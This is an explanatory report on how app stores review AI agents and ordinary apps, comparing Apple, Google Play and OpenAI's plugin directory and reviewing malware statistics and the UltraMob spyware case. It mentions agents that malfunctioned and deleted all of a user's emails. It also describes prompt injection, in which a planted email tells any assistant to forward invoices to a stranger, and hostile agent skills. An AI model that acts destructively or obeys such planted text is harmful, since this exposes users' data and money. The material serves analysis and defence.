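# App store review as de facto certification of AI agents: what it can and cannot catch

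## App stores, AI agents and what certification would mean

An app store is a catalogue of software whose owner decides what to include. The best known is Apple's App Store, where most iPhone users get their apps. Before listing a program, the owner checks it using software, people or both, a process known as store review. For most of their history, app stores dealt with ordinary apps, whose developers decide in advance what each button does. They are now starting to deal with AI agents, in which a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) chooses actions and carries them out through tools, instead of only replying in text. An agent can send an email, delete a file or buy a ticket, and it may do so through a sequence of steps that neither its developer nor a reviewer has ever seen.

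Someone deciding whether to install an agent often has little information beyond the fact that a store accepted it. That acceptance becomes de facto certification when users, firms or officials treat it as proof of safety, even though no certification scheme backs it.

### From account to removal

To offer a product in an app store, a developer opens an account and submits the product, which the store reviews before listing it. While the product stays up, the developer can update it and the store can remove it. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes one such process from start to finish. It covers the company's plugin directory, a reviewed catalogue of third-party tools and instructions that people can add to ChatGPT or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

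The developer first proves to OpenAI that the account belongs to a real person or company (developer verification), then uploads the plugin as a ZIP file. Automated checks go through the file and list their findings. The developer has to fix some of these before continuing and can send others to the review team. If the plugin connects to an outside service, the developer also gives reviewers what they need to test it, which includes a test account with sample data, a video, five tasks the plugin should complete and three it should decline. OpenAI gives the example of a note-taking plugin that should find notes about a product launch and decline a request to delete every note. If the team approves the plugin, the developer chooses when to publish it.

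Apple's *App Review Guidelines* similarly call for the final version of the app, complete descriptions, a demo account if the app has a login, and back-end servers that stay on during review. Apple says that experts review every app and that it scans each one for malware.

Developers keep changing their products after that. Apple wants developers to describe each new feature specifically in notes to the reviewers. With OpenAI, a developer who rewrites the instructions bundled with a plugin must upload a new ZIP, which goes through its own checks and review. Changes to the plugin's server don't require an upload, because OpenAI scans the server daily and lets eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks.

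A store's final power is removal. Apple expels developers who try to trick the review process. Its rules, as revised in June 2026, also let it take an app down until the developer can demonstrate improvements, or immediately if the conduct is egregious or repeated (quoted in MacRumors, *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps*, 2026).

### The parts of an agent

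Suppose an agent reads its user's mail and books travel. The user asks it to find the dates of a conference in their inbox and book a train that arrives the evening before.

The app on the phone shows the conversation, handles the sign-in and asks for access to the mail account. The language model usually runs on a server. It reads the request and chooses each step in turn, so it might search the inbox, then compare fares, then pay. The developer gives the model written instructions on how to do the job, such as to ask before spending money. The model can also call functions, known as tools, such as "search mail" or "reserve seat". The agent also takes in outside content, here the organiser's email and the railway's fare pages.

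Instructions and tools now come in standard formats. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the format to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic introduced it in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it.

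The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, does a similar job for tools. Before it, connecting ten AI applications to a hundred services could take up to a thousand separate connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one adapter, for a total of 110. A program that offers tools to an agent through MCP is called an MCP server. Some servers run on the user's own machine, but many run remotely. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* lists the developer's ability to update a server's behaviour independently as one of the advantages of using a server.

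A store sees some of these parts in the submitted package, meets others only in operation during a test, and never sees the rest.

| Part | In the travel example | In a phone app's package? | In a ChatGPT plugin's package? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App on the device | Conversation, sign-in, access requests | Yes | No; ChatGPT or Codex is the app |
| Language model | Picks each next step | Not if it runs on a server | No; OpenAI supplies it |
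| Written instructions | "Ask before paying" | Only if the developer builds them into the app | Yes, as skills |
| Tools | Search mail, reserve a seat | Only those in the app's own code | The address of a remote MCP server; its code stays with the developer |
| Outside content | Emails, fare pages | No | No |

A test account temporarily narrows these gaps by letting reviewers type requests and judge how the server-side parts respond. However, reviewers see the model and server only as they are that day, with sample data in the inbox.

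Outside content is the hardest part to deal with, because nobody submits it and the developer does not control it. An ordinary mail app displays a message and leaves the reader to decide what to do. An agent's model reads the message alongside the user's request and the developer's instructions, all as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from content. The agent may therefore wrongly treat text in a web page, message or file as an instruction, a failure called prompt injection. If an email in the inbox tells any assistant that reads it to forward recent invoices to a stranger, the travel agent may comply, even though its developer is honest and every file in the package is harmless.

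Li and colleagues argue that skills make the problem worse. A tool with defined inputs partly separates instructions from data, because the model has to fill in fields such as a date and a destination, but a skill file consists entirely of instructions. A hostile skill therefore has the same form as a useful one, and a reviewer has to judge what the instructions would lead an agent to do.

### When approval passes for a certificate

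A certificate is a statement by an accountable body that a named thing met a stated standard. Store approval looks much like this, because a large company has approved a product under published rules.

App store review is less like certification than it first appears. When the app is an AI agent, reviewers approve a package that contains only part of the working system. The standard also leaves much to their discretion. Apple tells developers that it will reject content that is "over the line", and explains where the line is by quoting a judge's remark, "I'll know it when I see it". Even after Apple approves a third-party app, its customer terms make the developer "solely responsible" for the app's content, its warranties and any claims about it. Apple's standard licence, which applies unless the developer supplies another, adds that customers use external services "at your sole risk". An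 agent's model and tools would seem to count as external services if they run on a server.

An app store can remove a product without finding that it failed the standard. Apple took down the music streaming app Musi in September 2024, and Musi sued. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case because Apple's developer agreement allows it to remove any app at any time "with or without cause" (*Apple Wins Musi App Store Removal Lawsuit*, 2026). A certifier that withdraws a certificate would normally have to say which requirement the holder had broken.

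OpenAI is more cautious about what a listing means. Its *Plugin guidelines* present the rules as a minimum standard and tell developers not to imply that OpenAI made or endorses their plugins. But the guidelines also describe the plugin ecosystem as "built on trust" and state that people expect safe experiences from ChatGPT and Codex.

So neither company explicitly certifies anything. People come to read approval as a certificate partly because customers never see what a store rejected, so being listed looks like having passed. The platforms' publicity also encourages this reading. Apple promises users "a safe experience" in its guidelines, and in an October 2025 statement printed in MacRumors' *Apple Scores Legal Victory as Judge Decertifies 2011 App Store Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025), it said it was investing to make the App Store "a safe and trusted place".

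In March 2021, Hadona Diep downloaded Toast Plus, an app that presented itself as a cryptocurrency wallet, and entered the private key to her holdings, according to the allegations set out in *Diep et al v. Apple, Inc* (2022), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The app was a phishing tool built to collect such keys. MediaPost's *Court Revives Claims Against Apple Over Phishing App* reports that Diep and a second plaintiff said they had thought the app was legitimate because of Apple's statements about its store.

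An appeals court partly revived their suit in March 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Suit Over Bogus Crypto Wallet App Revived by Ninth Circuit* (2024) explains that several claims failed because US law shields online platforms from liability for what other people publish on them, but that the shield does not cover Apple's own representations in authorising the app. In a later complaint reported by 9to5Mac, Danyell Shin said she had transferred more than $80,000 into an app called Swiftcrypt, which she trusted partly because it came from the App Store.

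People suing over a loss have reason to stress how much they relied on the defendant, so these cases are better evidence of what a store's language can lead to in court than of how ordinary users respond to it. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) provides better evidence about users, though on a small scale. Its researchers interviewed participants and showed them a label on Google's Android store saying that an app had undergone an "independent security review". Participants were unsure what such a review involved or who conducted it. Still, eleven Android users found the label helpful, and nine of the 12 iPhone users responded positively when asked whether a review of that kind would make the app more secure and boost their confidence. One participant said it made the app feel safer, but added that "whether or not that's true is another story". The label described an outside audit, not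 the store's own approval, but the interviews show that a mark can readily raise confidence among people who don't know what it stands for.

"Approved" also covers very different amounts of checking. A UK government *Literature review on security and privacy policies in apps and app stores* found that stores' security and privacy provisions vary considerably and that many users have concerns about whether they can trust apps. Users of agent skills are in a similar position. Li and colleagues write that these users have little guidance beyond the vendor's advice to install skills only from trusted sources, and a user who follows that advice will naturally treat a listing in a well-known directory as a sign of trustworthiness.

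### A checkpoint takes shape

Review of add-ons for AI systems began early and then largely lapsed. ChatGPT plugins, which ran from 2023 to April 2024, had a store that required both automated and human review. The formats that followed had no such requirement. Li and colleagues describe MCP as fully decentralised, with users typically installing servers directly from developers' code repositories. They also find that the major skill hubs, the public sites where people publish, search for and install agent skills, require no security review before publication. These hubs hold hundreds of thousands of skills. In February 2026, a coordinated campaign used at least 1,184 skills in one hub to steal login credentials.

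OpenAI reopened its own screening process for developers on 17 December 2025. *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) invited submissions to a directory inside the chatbot and said that apps meeting OpenAI's "quality and safety standards" would be eligible for publication. OpenAI has since renamed the directory's listings "plugins".

Apple's plans are known only from press reports. *Apple is working to incorporate AI agents on the App Store* (9to5Mac, 2026) quotes a May 2026 report in the technology publication The Information that Apple staff were designing a system to admit agents while holding them to the store's privacy and security standards. The report's sources described worries that some agents can build small apps on the spot, after Apple has approved the app they run in, and that others have malfunctioned and deleted all of a user's emails.

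MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* reports that in March 2026 Apple began blocking updates to some "vibe coding" apps, which let people create software by describing it in plain language. Apple's rules forbid apps from running code that changes what they or other apps do. An agent that writes a small program to finish a task comes close to breaking the same rule, so Apple would have to relax the rule or find a way to contain the programs such agents write.

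The latest report, from 6 December 2026, is *Apple Is Considering an App Store for iPhone AI Agents* (Quintet, 2026). It summarises a Bloomberg newsletter in which Mark Gurman wrote that Apple had discussed a store for agents internally. One idea was that downloading an app would also install an agent from the same developer, much as some apps now install an extension for Apple's Messages. Apple has not announced such a store. In a separate project, it has said that in the spring it will start taking App Store submissions that let Siri, its voice assistant, carry out actions inside other companies' apps. If agents did arrive bundled with apps, a person who wanted only an airline's app could also get the airline's agent, and Quintet notes that nobody yet knows what such an agent could do or what access it would need.

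How much that person could learn from a listing depends on four questions. What does review catch at entry, given that reviewers can examine only some of the agent's parts? What does it miss, either because someone has hidden a harmful purpose or because an honestly made agent goes wrong in a situation nobody tested? How much of the original judgement still holds after the developer changes the server, the model or the instructions? And does the company that runs the store, which earns money from what it approves, have reason to be strict?

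## What stores check before they admit an agent

Suppose the developer of the travel agent wants to offer it as an iPhone app, an Android app and a ChatGPT plugin. The agent does much the same job in all three, but Apple, Google and OpenAI ask for different materials, and each sees a different part of the product.

### Apple's App Store

Apple wants the finished app, its description, screenshots and privacy information. The travel agent's demo account would need a mailbox for the agent to work on. A developer who can't provide such an account for legal or security reasons may build in a demo mode that shows every feature, if Apple agrees beforehand. Apple rejects apps that crash and forbids hidden, dormant or undocumented features.

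Apple's checklist does not require the developer to hand over the server's code, the instructions stored there or the language model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces). The code and instructions would be more useful to a reviewer than the weights, because they largely determine when the agent pays and where it sends the mail it has read. Nobody can yet tell how a model will behave by reading its weights.

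Apple's Guideline 4.7 lets apps offer "certain software that is not embedded in the binary", the compiled program that the developer uploads (2024 wording, reproduced on cur.at). This software includes chatbots and plug-ins. The developer is responsible for all of it, and Apple rejects the app if any of it breaks a guideline. Developers also need Apple's permission to give it access to the phone's own functions (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use*). A travel agent whose model runs on a server seems to fall under 4.7. Apple therefore knowingly admits software that it has no copy of, and relies on the developer to answer for it.

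In November 2025 Apple added a sentence to guideline 5.1.2(i), which covers personal data. The sentence, quoted in iDrop News' *Apple’s New App Store Rules Aim to Stamp Out Copycat Apps*, requires developers to clearly disclose any sharing of personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get the user's explicit permission first. The travel agent's user therefore has to agree before it sends emails to another company's model, but the requirement does not seem to apply if the developer runs its own model.

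Apple enforces this rule. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer quoted a rejection notice that named an iPad Air as the test device. Apple wrote that the app "appears" to share personal data with an AI service without explaining what it sends, identifying the recipient or asking permission. The word "appears" suggests that Apple was judging the app from the outside. The rule makes developers disclose which company receives the user's mail, but it doesn't cover what the agent does after reading it.

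Apple also applies both guidelines to apps that reach iPhones in the EU from outside its store, which go through a narrower check called notarisation. The company last revised its guidelines on 16 October 2026. *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* (Rijo, 2026) lists seven changes, none of them to 4.7. One is to Section 5, which contains the privacy rules, but Apple described the edit as a measure against nonconsensual intimate imagery and bait-and-switch apps, which hide their real purpose until after approval.

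### Google Play

Google Play, the main store for Android phones, has a policy on what AI apps produce. *AI-Generated Content* requires developers to prevent their apps from generating prohibited material, such as content that facilitates child abuse, and to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. In 2025, Google explained that the policy covers chatbots for which conversation is a central feature, but not productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as an email app that suggests drafts. The travel agent is probably covered, since people talk to it, but only for what it tells them. If an ordinary mail app gained an agent, its maker might argue that the policy doesn't apply.

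Google's clearest rule on agents is in its terms for Android's AccessibilityService API, which lets an app read the screen and press buttons in other apps. Screen readers for blind people use this API, and an agent could use it to operate the railway's app much as the user would. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits any use that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Automation that follows a fixed script written by a person is still allowed. The wording took effect on 28 January 2026. When announcing it, Google (2025) explained that autonomous apps could change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

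Google exempts tools whose main purpose is to help people with disabilities, so these may act autonomously. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify just because it would help some disabled people. Developers of other apps that use the API must declare their app's purpose and the data it collects, and link to a short video. The video shows the app opening, the consent screen, what happens if the user refuses, and a core feature that depends on the API. The developer chooses the path through the app that the video demonstrates.

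The ban covers only one way for an agent to act autonomously. A travel agent that reaches the mailbox and the railway through their online services does not need the accessibility function, so the ban does not affect it. Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy is broader and prohibits unauthorised access to, or interference with, other apps, devices and services. That would cover an agent that broke into an account, but it is harder to apply to one that makes poor use of access its owner gave it.

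Meanwhile, Google is building an approved route. In a March 2026 newsletter, Google (2026) described Android as becoming a system in which agents can act across apps, and introduced AppFunctions, a library that lets apps offer their functions to agents. The railway could use it to offer seat reservations. Google announced on 29 October 2026 that, from 14 April 2027, developers may not use AppFunctions to deceive or manipulate AI agents, bypass security controls or interfere with other apps (*Policy Deadlines*). The rule is an early attempt by a phone platform to deal with something close to prompt injection. It protects agents from dishonest apps but sets no standard for how agents should use honest ones.

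Other rules limit what data an app can access. From 27 January 2027, Google Play apps that don't need the user's whole contact list must use a picker that shares only the contacts the user selects. Help Net Security's *Google Play is changing how Android apps access your contacts and location* reports that Google also planned automatic checks from 27 October 2026 that would warn developers about contact and location permissions before they submit an app. None of these forms or checks requires the server's code, the agent's instructions or the model.

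### The ChatGPT plugin directory

The developer submits the travel agent to OpenAI as skills plus the address of the MCP server that provides its mail and railway tools. The server must be on a public domain so that OpenAI can connect to it.

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* describes the next step, a tool scan. The dashboard contacts the server and copies each tool's name, description, inputs, outputs, login requirements and labels, and the server's general instructions to the model. OpenAI keeps these definitions but "not a copy of your server implementation". Its reviewers can read that a tool reserves one seat on a given train, but they can't inspect the code that makes the reservation.

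The three labels are yes-or-no statements of whether a tool only reads data, whether it can do something destructive or irreversible, and whether it deals with the open internet or other open-ended destinations. "Search mail" would be read-only, while "reserve a seat" would need the destructive label if the booking could not be reversed. If a developer's own server marks a tool as able to change things, describing it to reviewers as "functionally read-only" has no effect. OpenAI's current plugin guidelines no longer require written justifications for the labels, although the page on server requirements still refers to them.

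OpenAI says it may use automated scans or manual reviews, but doesn't promise that a person will do every part of the review. Its common reasons for rejection give a fair idea of what it tests: reviewers could not log in, a test case gave the wrong result, the server returned a kind of personal data that the privacy policy didn't mention, or a label didn't match what the tool did. The developer writes the handful of test cases. For business products that run a separate server for each customer, OpenAI examines one working example and the pattern of the other addresses, but it offers this arrangement only to trusted developers with whom it has an established relationship.

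OpenAI tells developers to request only the data a task needs, and rules out collecting the full conversation or precise location "just in case". Plugins may not collect or process payment card data, protected health information, government ID numbers, passwords or one-time login codes. The travel agent would find this second rule hard to keep, because real inboxes contain login codes and letters from clinics, and a search for conference dates might turn some up. A reviewer working with a sample mailbox is unlikely to see this happen.

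Even so, OpenAI sees more of the agent than Apple does. It supplies the model, can read the tool descriptions and the server's instructions, and scans the skills automatically. It also requires developers to expose each operation as a separate tool, a rule that makes sense only for agents. Developers can't submit one general-purpose tool that looks up further operations later, because reviewers would then approve a list that omitted most of the possible actions.

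### Few rules about action

The rules of all three stores fall into four groups. Content rules govern what a product shows or says, privacy rules govern the data it collects, and function rules require it to work as described. Rules on safety of action would cover what an agent may do on someone's behalf, what it must never do, and when it must ask first.

| Store | Content | Privacy | Function | Safety of action |
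|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | No offensive or harmful material; the developer answers for chatbots and plug-ins | Permission before personal data goes to third-party AI | No crashes, hidden features or misleading descriptions | General rules on physical harm, not written for agents |
| Google | No prohibited AI output; reporting inside the app | Limits on contacts and location; disclosure and consent | No interference with other apps or devices | No autonomous action through the accessibility function; from April 2027, no deceiving agents through AppFunctions |
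| OpenAI | Suitable for users aged 13 and over; a list of banned goods | Minimal inputs; no card, health, ID or login data | Tools match their descriptions; test cases pass | Stay within the user's task; one tool per operation; labels on risky tools; no money transfers |

The "Safety" chapter of Apple's guidelines has seven parts, which cover objectionable content, users' posts, children's apps, physical harm, developers' contact details, data security and apps for reporting crime. The physical harm rules address consequences in the world, for instance by restricting drug dosage calculators, but they were written for apps that inform a person who then acts. The stores' recent announcements about AI safety are also mainly about content. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026) set out Google Play's position on nonconsensual intimate imagery, which Apple also addressed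 in October. Such images do serious harm, but removing every app that makes them would not help a store judge whether an agent will delete the wrong email.

OpenAI restricts agents' actions the most. Plugins must act "only within the user-authorized task", may not hide side effects, and may not carry out money transfers, cryptocurrency transfers or investment trades. Sales normally have to finish on the seller's own website. If OpenAI allows plugins to sell train tickets, the travel agent could find the train, but the user would pay on the railway's site. This prevents the agent from making the most expensive mistake, and a reviewer can check for it fairly easily by looking at the list of tools.

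It is much harder to check at intake whether an agent will stay within the user's task, because that depends on how the model handles requests nobody has made yet. OpenAI's labels don't guarantee this either. Under the guidelines, labels inform ChatGPT's safeguards but do not replace human confirmation before an irreversible step. The travel agent could therefore meet every content, privacy and function rule in the table and still buy a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day.

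### Who is behind the account

OpenAI rejects any plugin whose developer has not verified the personal or business name shown in the directory. Developer verification is mainly useful after something goes wrong, because the platform has someone to ban and a victim has someone to report or sue. Verification also makes returning harder for an expelled developer. It proves nothing about the software, and a company that legally exists can still be a shell. Apple said in October 2026 that it had terminated more than 193,000 developer accounts the year before for fraud and abuse, according to Rijo.

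Stores sometimes check who the developer is when the app itself would be hard to inspect. Apple accepts cryptocurrency wallets only from developers enrolled as organisations. It accepts drug dosage calculators only from manufacturers, hospitals, universities and similar bodies, or with a regulator's approval. A store could treat agents that spend money or read mail the same way, though this would shut out many individual developers whose products are sound.

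Google is extending verification beyond its own store. Android owners can also sideload apps, which means getting them from other stores or directly from a developer's website. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that since 30 September 2026, apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have had to be registered by a verified developer before people can install them normally on certified Android devices. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the requirement expands worldwide in January 2027 and is set to cover every source of apps. Google says that 99% of apps on Play were registered automatically, so most of the new work falls on developers who distribute elsewhere.

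Many of them object. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, says that to register, developers must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, and provide government identification, evidence of their private signing key (the secret code that marks an app as the developer's own) and a list of all current and future app identifiers. The campaigners argue that people bought Android devices on the promise that they could run whatever software they chose. They also say that developers will need Google's approval even to share an app with friends. Keep Android Open quotes F-Droid, the most popular store for free and open-source Android apps, as calling the change an "existential threat". F-Droid is still investing in its store and presented a completely rewritten version in September 2026 (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*).

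Google has responded with exceptions. Google's *Android developer verification* describes a limited account that lets students, teachers and hobbyists share apps with up to 20 devices without paying a fee or showing government ID. Phone owners can still install unregistered apps from a computer with a developer tool, or on the phone through what Google calls the advanced flow. Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* describes the advanced flow as a procedure with security checkpoints designed to resist scams in which a criminal pressures someone into installing an app.

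These exceptions answer part of the criticism. The campaign's claim that there will be "no opt-out" is wrong as long as the advanced flow exists, and a student can share an app with a few friends. But 20 devices are too few for a public app store, and most people probably won't complete a procedure that Google has deliberately made inconvenient. Google will still decide whose apps install easily, including apps it does not distribute.

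Registration links an agent distributed outside Play to a named developer. None of the requirements the campaign lists involves examining what the app does. People may assume that Google has checked an agent if it installs without a warning, when Google has checked only the developer.

### How much attention a submission gets

Apple told a trade publication in October 2026 that its review team had processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks. Reviews took an average of 1.5 days for all apps and 14 hours for minor updates, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026).

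Those times show only how long developers wait. Apple's reported reply doesn't give the number of reviewers or the minutes they spend on each submission. If a person spent ten minutes on each one, the work would take 63,000 hours a week, or nearly 1,600 people working 40 hours each. In ten minutes, a reviewer could open the travel agent, log in and try a few requests, but couldn't find out how the agent handles an ambiguous fare or a hostile email. Any deeper examination therefore has to be automated or limited to a small share of submissions.

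App Store submissions have risen sharply. Mobilegamer.biz blames apps made with AI and says submissions jumped 84% year on year, citing an April report by The Information. The Information's headline applies the 84% to new apps in a quarter, which is a narrower measure because submissions also include updates and apps that Apple rejects. Neither measure shows how many of the apps were built with AI, although an App Store spokesperson said developers were "embracing the latest tools".

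Several small and mid-sized game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that Apple approvals, which used to take one or two days, were now taking up to several weeks. One studio had five apps that had waited more than a week, though Google Play had approved them all within 24 hours. The studios spoke anonymously and had an obvious interest in faster service, and another studio had seen no change for updates to its established game. Apple said that it had given priority to updates of existing apps and that some new apps take longer because they need extra scrutiny. The studios' accounts are therefore compatible with Apple's average, since many quick updates can keep it low while new apps wait. An agent new to the store would be in the slower group. OpenAI gives no estimate for its own reviews and refuses requests to speed them up.

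Apple also said that it had expanded its use of automation and improved its detection of abuse. One studio described rejections that seemed automated and rested on inaccurate conclusions, and said that reviewers had overlooked test accounts and review notes. For a game, this is an expensive annoyance, but most of the product is in the submitted package. When an agent's model and tools run on a server, a reviewer who never logs in to the test account sees little more than the screen where the user types.

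## How well review keeps malicious mobile apps out

Apple and Google have reviewed phone apps for more than a decade. Both publish yearly totals, and outside researchers have measured which apps end up on people's phones. AI agents have no record that long, so mobile malware is the best available guide to what store review can do against malicious developers.

### What the yearly totals count

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Apple's press release *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) lists the same rejections among the company's actions "to block bad actors from distributing malicious software". A reader could easily think that Apple had stopped two million malicious apps.

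Apple's two million rejected submissions cover rejections for any reason, as Heer (2026) guessed in *Government Malware Was Just Sitting in Apple's App Store for Months*. He thought it would be extraordinary if more than a fifth of all submissions were fraudulent. In Apple's transparency report, 1,354,418 rejections cited the guidelines' chapter on performance, 495,673 legal rules, 415,532 design, 283,820 business rules and 151,159 safety. These add up to more than the total because one submission can break several rules. The total includes apps that crash when they open. Apple later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected, which also suggests that many of the developers had made ordinary mistakes.

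None of the chapters deals only with malware. Apple's ban on hidden features is in the performance chapter, its privacy rules are in the legal chapter, and much of the safety chapter is about offensive content. Apple rejected over 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features, about one in every 400 it reviewed. That figure, from the press release, is the closest thing to a count of concealed functions, but it probably includes submissions whose developers forgot to mention something harmless.

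Apple's removals are more revealing, because every app it removes has passed review at least once. Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud in 2025, up from the 38,315 that MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) reports for 2024. Nearly 59,000 of the apps removed in 2025 were bait-and-switch apps. The increase could mean that more fraud got in or that Apple got better at finding it afterwards. Apple doesn't say how many of the removed apps contained malicious code.

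Google reports that it kept more than 1.75 million apps off Google Play in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. The apps had violated some policy but were not necessarily malware. Both totals were lower than in either of the previous two years. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* gives totals of 2.36 million apps and 158,000 accounts for 2024, and 2.28 million apps and 333,000 accounts for 2023.

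| Figure for 2025 | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: 2,093,244 rejections | Submissions that broke any guideline, including repeat attempts and updates | How many were malicious |
| Apple: 22,000+ rejections for hidden features | Submissions with functions the developer had not disclosed | How many developers hid something on purpose |
| Apple: 90,608 removals for fraud | Apps that Apple had earlier approved | How many people they harmed first |
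| Apple: 193,035 accounts closed | Developer accounts, nearly all closed for fraud | How many owners came back under another name |
| Google: 1.75 million+ apps blocked | Apps that broke any policy | How many were malicious |
| Google: 80,000+ accounts banned | Developers who tried to publish harmful apps | How many others succeeded |

The number of apps a store rejects depends on how many bad apps are submitted as well as how many the reviewers notice, so a store can describe either a rise or a fall as a success. Google argues that it is blocking fewer apps because bad actors are being deterred. That may be so, but Google has also introduced checks that warn developers about common problems before they submit, and these would lower the number of blocked apps even if just as many criminals kept trying. The number would also fall if harmful apps had become harder to recognise. Apple presents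 its total, which rose from 1.93 million the year before, as evidence of its vigilance.

The totals show that the stores turn away a very large number of submissions. Google also says it stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data, and Apple says it flagged over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations. Without review, many of these apps would presumably have reached users as they were.

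### Where Android's unwanted apps come from

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) used records from about 12 million Android devices whose owners had agreed to share data with a large security company. The records covered June to September 2019 and showed which apps were on each device. For most installations, they also identified the program that had installed the app, such as Google Play, another store or a web browser.

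The researchers looked up 4.6 million app files on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, and called a file unwanted if at least four products flagged it. About 40% of the flagged files were malware, and the rest were what the industry calls potentially unwanted programs, such as apps that bombard people with advertisements. By this definition, 18.3% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app in the four months.

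| Where the app came from | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of its app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Backup and phone-transfer tools | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Package installers, mostly used by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Software preinstalled by phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
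| Web browsers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Google Play was the safest of the large sources, but it also delivered two-thirds of the unwanted apps because people install so much from it. Play accounted for about 15 times as many installs as all the other stores together. Although an install from one of those other stores was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted, Play still delivered more than six times as many unwanted installs as those stores combined.

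The last column shows a wider gap, 0.6% against 3.2%, because it counts each app file once, however many people installed it. Each figure is the percentage of a source's installed files that antivirus products flagged. Kotzias and colleagues call this a detection ratio, but it does not measure how many bad submissions Google caught.

The other stores also differed greatly from one another, which suggests that having a store does not by itself protect users much. The ratio was 0.7% for Amazon's store and 0.9% for the phone maker Vivo's, both close to Google's, but 11.7% for Huawei's and 10.5% for the Iranian store Bazaar.

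Kotzias and colleagues make a good case that Google Play's defences work. Makers of unwanted apps have more to gain from Play than from anywhere else, since it offers them visibility and a reputation, yet a smaller share of its apps turned out to be unwanted. But the data can't separate the effect of review before listing from that of Google's other measures, such as banning accounts and removing apps later.

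The study is also limited to 2019 data from the devices of one security company's customers, and it underrepresents China, Indonesia and Nigeria. The researchers treated any file they had not looked up as harmless, so the true number of unwanted apps was probably higher. These limits affect the 18.3% figure more than the ranking of sources, unless a disproportionate share of the missed unwanted apps came from Play.

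China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center gives the usual official advice, which is to install apps only from official websites or regular app stores. On this evidence, following that advice lowers people's risk, but it may also lead them to stop looking for danger inside the store, where most people get most of their apps.

One piece of malware in the study, Necro, reached more than 680,000 of the devices. It was found in popular apps on Google Play, including the document scanner CamScanner, whose developers said it came from another company's advertising code. If their account is correct, the developer was honest, and checking its identity would not have kept Necro out. But Necro appeared in nearly 1,000 app files from 288 apps, and such wide reuse helps defenders, because once someone recognises the code, a store can search its whole catalogue for it.

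### What reviewers don't get to see

Malicious apps that pass review tend to hide their behaviour in a few ways. Some do nothing harmful until the short review is over. Others target only selected users, who don't include reviewers. A third group takes instructions from a server, so the submitted package doesn't show what the app will eventually do. Many also get sensitive permissions through a plausible feature. A reviewer has no obvious reason to object to a microphone request, for example, when the app has a function that needs one.

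These methods can all be combined, and they are not new. Academic researchers have repeatedly got test apps through the major stores' reviews since the early 2010s.

Concealment is harder, however, for an app that makes money from fake charges or intrusive advertising, because it has to misbehave in front of many people. Some of them complain, and antivirus companies collect copies. Its makers can publish variants from several developer accounts so that some survive when the store removes others, a practice that Kotzias and colleagues observed, but each variant gives the store another chance to notice the resemblance. Spies may want only one person's phone, and they can leave everyone else with a harmless app.

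Review sometimes misses even code that has appeared before. MacRumors' *Apple Removed Apps Infested With Screen Reading Malware* (February 2025) reported a case that the security company Kaspersky had uncovered. One reader asked in the comments how the apps had won approval if Apple had rejected or removed the same code before. If it had, Apple may have approved these apps before it learned to recognise the code, but review would not have protected users in the meantime.

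### UltraMob

A striking recent failure on Apple's store was MySupport, a spyware app that claimed to test mobile coverage for customers of Italian phone companies. An Italian digital rights group investigated it, named the spyware UltraMob, and published its findings on 30 November 2026.

Osservatorio Nessuno's *UltraMob* (2026) lists 11 versions of MySupport on the App Store, the first dated 2 April 2026 and the last 30 September. Apple's *App Store* (2025), a risk assessment required by EU law, states that both automated systems and trained people closely review every app and every update. If Apple followed that procedure, MySupport passed both automated and human review 11 times in six months.

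The researchers analysed the four versions released in September. Their analysis shows that Apple approved spyware repeatedly that month, but it does not show whether the first version, in April, could already spy on anyone. The developer may have added the worst parts after Apple approved a milder version.

Once active, the spyware could record through the microphone, track the phone's location, and copy contacts, photos and videos. Most of this access required the user's permission, so the app offered ordinary-looking features that seemed to need each permission. The final version could also read WhatsApp data by exploiting a publicly known iOS flaw.

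MySupport's spying functions stayed off for most people who downloaded it, because they ran only if the operators activated them for a particular person. A reviewer who opened the app would have found a network tool, and Osservatorio Nessuno concedes that the App Store screenshots might seem harmless.

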